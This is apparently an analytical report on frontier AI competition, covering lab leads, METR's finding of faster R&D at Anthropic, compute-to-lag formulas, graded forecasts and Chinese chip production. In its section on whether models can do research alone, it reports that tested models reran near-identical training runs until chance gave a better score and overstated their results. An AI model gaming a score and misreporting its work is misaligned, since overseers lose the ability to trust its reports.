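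xAI fell behind in the meantime. Its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scored 148.9 on Epoch AI's index, which put it more than eight months behind. In July, Musk said he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and called it the current leader in AI, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported. A month later Grok 4.6 scored essentially level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The two indexes weigh tasks differently, so part of the improvement may come from the change of measure. Even so, a company that had dropped well back was close to the front again within four months, which should not happen if leads feed on themselves as strongly as Anthropic's slides assumed.

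On 15 August, after the recovery, Musk said that the next version, Grok 4.7, had "a good chance of exceeding all current models in intelligence" (Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7*). By mid-September he described it as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not as good as Opus 5.1. He thought that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

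On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reported his prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, so by 10 February 2027 at the latest. Overtaking Opus 5.5 would not put xAI in first place, because Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

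Musk's judgements of existing models have been fairly accurate, and often unflattering to his own company. His forecasts fail in a consistent way, because he always predicts that his company will take the lead one or two releases later. His comparisons are therefore more reliable than his dates.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best argument that one company may yet pull away comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

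METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) wrote that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

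Anthropic described this feedback to investors in 2023, and an outside group has now found evidence of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the strongest interpretation of the finding. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI with little human help, less than a year away. He adds that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

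The estimate is less certain than the headline makes it seem, because other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to take part of the case on trust. That reason also suggests that rivals could still catch up, since otherwise Anthropic would have less need to hide its methods from them.

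Whether Anthropic pulls away for good depends on how much faster it is moving than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that each year Anthropic gains on the field by as much as half a year of progress at the old pace. If they all started level, after one year the others would need a little over four months, at their own faster pace, to reach the point Anthropic had reached. A lead of that size would be valuable and could grow, but rivals have closed larger ones.

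At the beginning of October 2025, Anthropic's best model was three points behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. By June 2026, Anthropic's best score had risen by about 14 points and OpenAI's by about 11, so Anthropic's faster progress had brought it level with OpenAI.

OpenAI was still close to Anthropic in November, the month METR published. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, each company's newest model, as the top two on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. If Anthropic alone had been compounding its advantage for a year, OpenAI should have been falling far behind by then.

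Epoch AI found that the frontier as a whole began to improve 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. No company turned that speed-up into a lasting lead, because competitors learned the new methods within months. This is an imperfect precedent for a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, because competitors can learn more from a published model about how it was trained than about how a company uses AI in its own research.

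### Can models do the research alone?

A faster pace would be much harder to match if the models could invent new methods by themselves, since a leader could then run thousands of AI researchers that nobody else had. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch's test of this ability. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The yardstick was a technique, from a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

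GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after Epoch adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still didn't match the human technique's gain, though they had probably learned of the paper in training. The models evidently had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

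Epoch's result and METR's are compatible because METR measured what people and models achieve together, while Epoch tested models without people. A laboratory can double its pace if models do the programming while people choose the ideas and check the results. Epoch's test covered one technique and a handful of attempts, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast, so it is weak evidence about 2027. But it shows that in late 2026 companies still needed human researchers, whom rivals could also hire.

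A second 2026 study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also found that models lacked the creativity and judgement for such work. According to the paper, limited computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress even after models acquire these abilities. METR saw no such obstacle at Anthropic over the coming year. If METR is right, the third case in the invented example, where the follower never speeds up, can still happen only if OpenAI, Google and the rest fail to get similar help from their own models. Nothing in the record so far suggests that they will fail.

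| Date | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic: nobody will catch the makers of the best 2025/26 models | Four companies led Epoch's index between March 2025 and June 2026 | Wrong for a single winner, not yet due for a closed group |
| June 2023 | Altman: hopeless to compete with OpenAI, if he meant large rivals too | Anthropic drew level in March 2024 | Wrong |
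| August 2023 | SemiAnalysis: Google will far exceed GPT-4's compute, if that meant a lasting lead | Google led for about three weeks at a time in 2025 | Wrong |
| July 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 is the smartest AI in the world | First or tied for 29 days | Right |
| August 2025 | Musk: Grok 5 will be out by the end of 2025 | Still unreleased in November 2026 | Wrong |
| August 2026 | Musk: Grok 4.7 has "a good chance" of beating all current models | Musk later put it level with Opus 5.0 | Cannot be scored, as he gave no probability |
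| November 2026 | Musk: Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Deadline is February 2027 | Not yet due |

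## Forecasts calculated from computing power

Most forecasts that followers would fall further behind start from computing power. The reasoning is that more compute makes better models, the leader has more compute, and export controls should preserve that advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Epoch AI and the scenario *AI 2027* all argued roughly this between 2024 and 2026. The argument can be written as a one-line formula, which gives a shorter lag for a tenfold compute disadvantage than most people would expect.

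### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year. The follower is now where the leader was T years ago. In those T years the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of G^T, which must equal R, so

T = log R / log G

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of G = 13.5 a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then log 10 / log 13.5 = 0.88 years behind, or 10.6 months, because that is how long ago the leader had the same amount.

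The formula can also estimate a deficit in computing power from an observed lag. China's average lag of seven months on Epoch's index implies an effective deficit of 13.5^(7/12), or only about 4.6-fold. A developer that has a tenth of the leader's chips and trails by seven months must be getting about 2.2 times as much out of each chip as the leader does, or have more chips than outsiders think.

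The lag grows with the logarithm of the leader's advantage, so even a large change in chips has a modest effect. At these growth rates, each doubling of the advantage adds 3.2 months. A lead of two years, the most that Gregory Allen thought realistic in 2025, would require an effective advantage of about 180-fold.

A growing compute gap also takes a long time to show up in the measured lag. Suppose the follower's compute grows threefold a year and the leader's grows 4.5-fold, while both use the same methods. After a year, the leader's advantage rises from 10-fold to 15-fold, but the lag rises only from 10.6 to 12.5 months. A single model release can move the measured lag by more than that, so a forecaster could be right about chips for years before anyone saw the effect in the models. The forward-looking gap, measured from the starting date, is a little longer at 12.6 months because the follower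 covers the distance at its own slower pace.

### How much the growth rates matter

The 13.5 in the example is a round figure, and published estimates differ. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that frontier training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that methods improve 2.8-fold a year. A company's total compute can grow faster than the compute used in its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total grew 4.4-fold, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027.

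Progress in methods is harder to measure than chips. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that his team had estimated this progress at 1.68-fold a year in 2020, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold. His guess may include some gains from better hardware, which would then count twice in the table below.

| Basis | Compute growth | Methods | G | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Deficit implied by a seven-month lag |
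|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 10.6 months | 4.6-fold |
| Recent frontier averages | 4.1 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 months | 4.2-fold |
| OpenAI's growth in 2025 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 11.0 months | 4.3-fold |
| Dean's forecast for the leader | 3.4 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 12.3 months | 3.7-fold |
| Slow progress in methods | 4.1 | 1.68 | 6.9 | 14.3 months | 3.1-fold |
| Fast progress in methods | 4.1 | 4 | 16.4 | 9.9 months | 5.1-fold |

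Across this range of growth rates, a tenfold deficit in computing power means a lag of 10 to 14 months. Chinese models have trailed by about six months since 2025, so the growth rates alone can't explain why the gap has been so small.

A sudden change of pace would matter more. If the doubled speed that METR found at Anthropic spread to the whole field, G would be 13.5 squared, and a tenfold compute deficit would put the follower only 5.3 months behind, half the earlier lag, even though the deficit itself had not shrunk.

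### Which compute to count

Forecasters disagree more about R than about G, because "ten times the compute" can refer to a country's chips, a company's chips or a single training run. The table applies the worked example's growth rates to four published comparisons.

| What the forecaster compared | R | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of large American AI companies and of DeepSeek, January 2025 | 2–3 | 3–5 months |
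| Advanced AI chips in the United States and in China, 2024 | 5 | 7 months |
| Chips used by OpenAI and by DeepSeek, 2025 | 5–10 | 7–11 months |
| Training compute of OpenAI's o1 and of DeepSeek's R1 | 10 | 11 months |

Forecasters can pick the row that gives the lag they want, from the shortest in the first row to the longest in the last. None of the four is obviously right. A country's total includes chips that are used for advertising or spread across dozens of small firms, while a count of the chips a country owns leaves out those its companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

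Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 about ten times that, although it calls the o1 figure speculative. From these estimates, the formula gives a lag of nearly 11 months, but R1 was only one to four months behind o1. If the compute figures are right, DeepSeek got at least four times as much from its compute as the formula assumes.

Amodei explains this convincingly. Both companies had just begun to train models by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that work. They were still spending very little on that stage, and raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million produced enormous gains. For a short time, total compute was a poor predictor of who could build a good reasoning model.

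### Aschenbrenner on American secrets

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted a long American lead over China if American companies could protect their research. He wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that American labs should be "years ahead" by default. He thought their secret methods were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, and that export controls perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs.

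He also expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, half of it from chips and half from methods. At that rate, the formula makes an advantage of 10 to 100 times equal to a lead of one to two years, which is also the lead he hoped to keep. A threefold increase in costs equals just under six months, so by his figures secrecy mattered two to four times as much as chips.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that effective compute would grow tenfold a year has held up. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post that graded his predictions, marked this one as on track and cited an earlier audit by Nathan Delisle. The figures from Fogelson and colleagues multiply to 11.5-fold growth, which is close to his forecast.

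His forecast about capability did much worse. He expected "far more divergence" between countries, but China's lag shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about five months in July 2026. The gap on Epoch's index grew from three points to about five over the same period, which slightly supports his forecast, but the lead is still far short of years.

Aschenbrenner expected the lead only if the labs kept their secrets, and he warned that they were on course to leak the most important ones to China within 12 to 24 months. He could therefore say that China kept up because of leaks. Outsiders can't check how much Chinese companies stole, but the scorecard counts some of DeepSeek's improvements as real innovations, so leaks are unlikely to be the full explanation. His forecast was wrong as a plain prediction that American labs would be years ahead, but it can't be scored as a prediction of what would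 happen under tight security.

The scorecard rates as "wrong" Aschenbrenner's related claim that proprietary methods would give America a durable advantage. A commenter objected that investors were still putting a lot of money into the leading companies, which suggests that they believe in such an advantage. The scorer accepted that the miss was not huge, and promised to reopen the question if open models fell more than about 18 months behind the frontier for two generations in a row.

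But in the same chapter he wrote, without giving a date, that China might well be able to "brutely outbuild" the United States in compute, since it would find it much easier to power a 100-gigawatt cluster.

### Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls

In January 2025, Dario Amodei responded to the panic over R1 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier. He argued that DeepSeek had followed the normal trend in costs and that its success was no reason to give up the controls.

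He compared DeepSeek's V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to 12 months earlier. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and he estimated the gap, generously to DeepSeek, at about a factor of two in compute. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been "on trend". He concluded that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money. On the Artificial Analysis index, V3 lagged by 9.8 months, near the top of his range.

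In the essay, he also said he thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He expected that gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters, and was certain that several American companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027.

He was right about the millions of chips, if they are counted in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about five million, a quarter of the world's total. The five largest American cloud companies together own over 70%, so the other four average more than two million each. The evidence on the gap's growth is less clear, but it suggests he was right that the gap would grow and overestimated how much. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the American advantage in training compute had grown, though not dramatically,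 and guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in overall compute had hardly changed.

His forecast about capability was wrong. He wrote that several companies could build good reasoning models at that moment, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on reinforcement learning rose. Spending did rise, yet over the following year and a half DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all released reasoning models that were within about half a year of the frontier. He was right that R1 had come out at an unusually good time for followers, since Chinese models fell further behind in the months after its release.

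His largest forecast is not yet due. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, both China and America would have such AI. If not, only America and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting the chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $100 billion.

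Critics drew the opposite lesson from the same event. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. Asia Society later argued that the narrowing gap was evidence against any strategy of denying China compute.

The controls raise R in the formula by taking away chips, but may also lower it by encouraging better methods. The lag reflects the net effect, so we can't tell from a short lag alone whether the controls failed. Without the controls, the lag might have been twice as long or half as long. Even Anthropic has since written that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence, despite a substantial American lead in compute.

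### China in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models.

The second figure was accurate. The best Chinese models released between April and July 2026 were 4.5 to 6.5 months behind on Epoch's index. The story compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, which may include unreleased ones, so this holds only for released models.

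No one has published a measurement good enough to test the 12%. Epoch's figure for the five American cloud companies leaves less than 30% of compute for everyone else, but much of that belongs to other American firms and to Europe and the Gulf. Ownership figures also don't show who uses the compute. Dean's estimate assumes that China uses about half of the compute in the rest of the world, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore.

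Dean's forecasts of total compute are easier to check. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to slightly more than double, from 8.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 18 million a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, so he underestimated its growth.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why a large American advantage in chips would produce only a small lead. The United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. But American chips are split among many companies. AI Futures Project expected China to put two thirds of its share, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national project, while the leading American project would have 15% to 20%. The leading American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the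 Chinese one.

At the growth rates in the worked example, a ratio between 1.5 and 2 gives a lag of two to three months. The authors forecast three to six months through 2028, which allows for China's less efficient chips. They also doubted that Chinese talent could close the gap, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their model of research, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the world's best, would speed up progress only 25-fold.

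The forecast was right, but its reasoning was partly wrong. In the story, China's government starts merging the country's AI companies in mid-2026. In reality, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu kept competing, and the lag was still about six months. With chips spread across competing companies, the formula would have given a longer lag. The forecast's figures for 2025 put DeepSeek at barely 1% of world compute and OpenAI at 5% to 10%, which implies a lag of seven to 11 months. Something other than the concentration of chips kept Chinese companies closer than that.

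The AI Futures Project also graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, although compute was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run, because the project doubted that any company had done one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The project did not grade its forecasts of China's share of compute or of how far China lagged.

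AI 2027 predicted that OpenBrain's American rivals would be three to nine months behind it. When the forecasters graded this prediction, they found that the top companies were within two months of one another, so the predicted lead was too large. At the scenario's growth rates, a lead of three to nine months would require roughly two to six times the effective compute of the nearest rival. No company had that advantage. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably led on compute in 2025, so the company with the most compute had at least one rival with a similar amount.

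In the story, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain by autumn 2027 because Chinese spies stole one of OpenBrain's models that February. The forecast's date has not yet arrived, and the predicted gap depends more on security than on chips.

### Epoch on companies with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. It considered three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

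Leading companies probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and reasoning models. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more chips can test more ideas. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. However, a shortage of chips does push companies to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several.

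Copying can be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Still, a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three more months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those who publish. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't get everything they need by copying.

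Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three. Smaller Qwen models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less compute than usual to reach a given score on a science test, and over a hundred times less on a mathematics test. The reduction is smaller across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model built using distillation and other techniques, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text.

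Followers don't need much data to learn from a leader's model. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass on R1's skills, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the student models did not match R1, which scored 71.5% on the science test, compared with 62% for the 32-billion-parameter student and 34% for the smallest. A leader can also limit copying by keeping its best models private, and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

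Epoch's rough conclusion was that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. In the formula, a threefold gain would cut the effective deficit from tenfold to 3.3-fold, and the lag from 10.6 months to 5.5. The latter figure is very close to the lag in Epoch's index for 2026.

The match is encouraging but not proof, because hidden chips or a better method of any kind would have the same effect on the lag. The tenfold figure is also uncertain for Moonshot and Alibaba, which built the best Chinese models of 2026. It compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Alibaba is far richer than either MiniMax or Zhipu.

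Epoch thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Its earlier *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had argued that Chinese chips were too prone to defects, and too scattered among companies, to supply frontier training. Epoch also saw reasons for the gap to grow, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it might already be widening. Epoch made no firm forecast beyond three years. The lag in September 2026 was about the same as in April, which fits the forecast so far, but nobody can score it before 2028.

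The table separates the forecasts about compute from those about capability.

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Compute | Right |
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | American labs will be years ahead | Capability | Wrong, or cannot be scored if it depended on keeping secrets |
| January 2025, Amodei | Several American companies will have millions of chips | Compute | Right |
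| January 2025, Amodei | DeepSeek's deficit in chips will grow greatly | Compute | Right in direction but wrong in size |
| January 2025, Amodei | Several companies can make good reasoning models only for a short time | Capability | Wrong |
| January 2025, Amodei | Only America and its allies will have the most powerful AI if China lacks millions of chips | Capability | Not yet due |
| April 2025, Dean | The world's AI compute slightly more than doubles in 2025 | Compute | Right in direction but wrong in size |
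| April 2025, *AI 2027* | China has about 12% of world AI compute in mid-2026 | Compute | Cannot be scored |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Capability | Right |
| April 2026, Epoch AI | The gap between the United States and China won't narrow much for two or three years | Both | Not yet due |

The forecasts about compute were more accurate than those about capability. The supply of chips depends on orders and budgets that companies announce a year or more ahead. Predicting a capability gap from a compute gap also requires guessing how well the follower will use its compute, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei both underestimated.

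### Whether small developers converge with large ones

All of these forecasts concern followers whose compute is growing fast. In 2025, MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson considered the harder case of a developer whose budget never grows. They argued that even this developer's "meek models" would eventually perform as well as the leaders' models. In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, showed that whether such a developer catches up depends on what one measures.

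A developer with a fixed budget still benefits from cheaper chips and better methods. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computing and methods improve 2.8-fold, so this developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year. The leader gets the same benefits and also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows about 11.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller developer's effective compute grows 55% as fast as the leader's, so after ten years it reaches the level the leader reached after five and a half.

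An invented example shows how that affects different measures. Both developers start with a model that gets a single step of a task right half the time, and the leader halves its error rate every year. A longer task fails if any step goes wrong. The last two columns give how many steps in a row each model can complete half the time.

| Year | Leader's score on one step | Small developer's score | Difference | Months behind | Leader's task length | Small developer's task length |
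|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 | 1 step | 1 step |
| 2 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 10.8 points | 11 | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| 4 | 96.9% | 89.1% | 7.8 points | 22 | 22 steps | 6 steps |
| 6 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 4.3 points | 32 | 88 steps | 13 steps |
| 10 | 99.95% | 98.9% | 1.1 points | 54 | 1,419 steps | 62 steps |

The gap between the same two models looks different on each of three measures. On the single-step score, the small developer falls behind at first and then almost catches up. On task length, the leader's advantage grows from less than double to 23-fold. The small developer's lag in months grows without limit.

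Real error rates probably fall more slowly than this. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which is nearly two years of compute growth for the leader. The result would have the same shape but take longer to appear.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, because both approach the same limit. They also show that the gap is permanent on most measures without a limit. The exceptions are measures that rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in a straight line, and the two lines move apart. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant gap, so the gap closes only on measures that rise more slowly than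 that.

The right measure depends on what the user needs. Chess programs are still improving, and stronger ones still beat weaker ones. But a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for more. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about its success rate on short tasks, and will notice less and less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. A programmer who wants to hand over whole projects will keep noticing the difference, because they care about how long a task the model can complete.

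Part of the disagreement over China comes from how the gap is measured. Fogelson and colleagues point out that capability on a scale like Epoch's rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If China's effective compute deficit stays constant, its lag in months and its gap in points should also stay constant, even as the gap in percentage scores on any one benchmark shrinks.

Neither argument gives dates, so neither can be scored. The convergence result describes the very long run, and the gap on a bounded measure has to rise before it falls. The result also assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. If the leaders kept most of their methods secret, the small developer would improve more slowly, though it would still catch up on bounded measures as long as some progress reached it. In a contest with only one winner, such as bidding for a single government contract, a very small lead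 may be enough.

For export controls, the type of harm matters more than the exact length of the lag. Limiting a rival's compute only delays harms that require a fixed level of capability, such as helping an amateur reproduce a known software attack. But if the harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how fast, a lasting advantage in compute can give a lasting advantage in capability.

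## Forecasts of Chinese AI chip production

Export controls can limit China's computing power only while Chinese factories can't replace the chips that the United States won't sell. Since 2022, officials and analysts have therefore tried to forecast how good Chinese AI chips would become and how many China would make. Several underestimated the number of chips, but forecasts of total computing power were more accurate, because Chinese chips are weak and American output has grown even faster.

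Nearly all these forecasts concern Huawei, the telecoms and phone company that designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures many of Huawei's designs. The forecasts don't count the foreign chips that Chinese developers also rent, buy and smuggle.

### Chips, performance and total computing power

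Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that in 2026 Huawei would make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance. Huawei's chips from that year would therefore have about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

Analysts usually give the total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 1.5 million chips of 2026 at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million at 23 million. The measure ignores Huawei's weaker software. It also ignores memory, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT moves data half as fast as Nvidia's B300, so on some jobs the gap per chip is closer to twofold than to the roughly sevenfold gap these totals imply.

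Huawei's output can rise while China's share of the world's new AI computing power falls. The example below counts Huawei's output as all of China's and assumes that every chip Huawei made in 2025 was a 910C, its best at the time.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Up 88% |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 0.76 | 0.59 | Down 23% |
| China's new computing power (H100 equivalents) | 610,000 | 880,000 | Up 45% |
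| World's new computing power (H100 equivalents) | 15 million | 37.5 million | Up 150% |
| China's share | 4.1% | 2.3% | Down by about two fifths |

The Huawei figures come from Epoch's estimates. The world total of 15 million is an invented round number. Its growth rate comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, where Josh You found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. A different starting number would change both shares but not the ratio between them. Some of Huawei's 2025 chips were weaker than the 910C, so its computing power grew by more than 45%, though probably by much less than 150%.

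### The manufacturing process

A chip's manufacturing process determines how small its transistors are, and therefore how many fit in a given area. Chipmakers name processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser chip, though the names no longer correspond to any real length. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

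American officials introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Their stated aim was to limit Chinese firms' ability to make the highest-end chips, according to the SemiAnalysis article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023). Many people took this to mean that SMIC would be limited to older processes. Anyone who expected the controls to keep SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips was proved wrong less than a year later, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. Huawei's own subsidiary had designed the processor and SMIC had made it, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

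The SemiAnalysis article concluded that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". That erred in the opposite direction, because one phone chip showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but not how many it could make or whether it could go further. Three years later, SMIC's best process is still in what Epoch calls the 5–7 nanometre class. In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed out that Nvidia last used a 7-nanometre process for the A100, released in 2020. McGuire, who wrote the paper, is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and argues for keeping the controls.

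Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%. The 5-nanometre forecast runs until 2030, but so far export controls have slowed SMIC much more since it reached 7 nanometres than before.

### Lithography machines

SMIC has trouble going further because of lithography, the step in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and can draw finer lines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC therefore has to make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, which takes longer, costs more and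 creates more chances for defects.

In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV machines. That December, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early in the year, which could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

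The prototype doesn't show that Fouquet was wrong, because he gave no number of years and ASML itself needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China may well need less time, because its engineers already know that the method works, and Reuters reported that the team included former ASML engineers.

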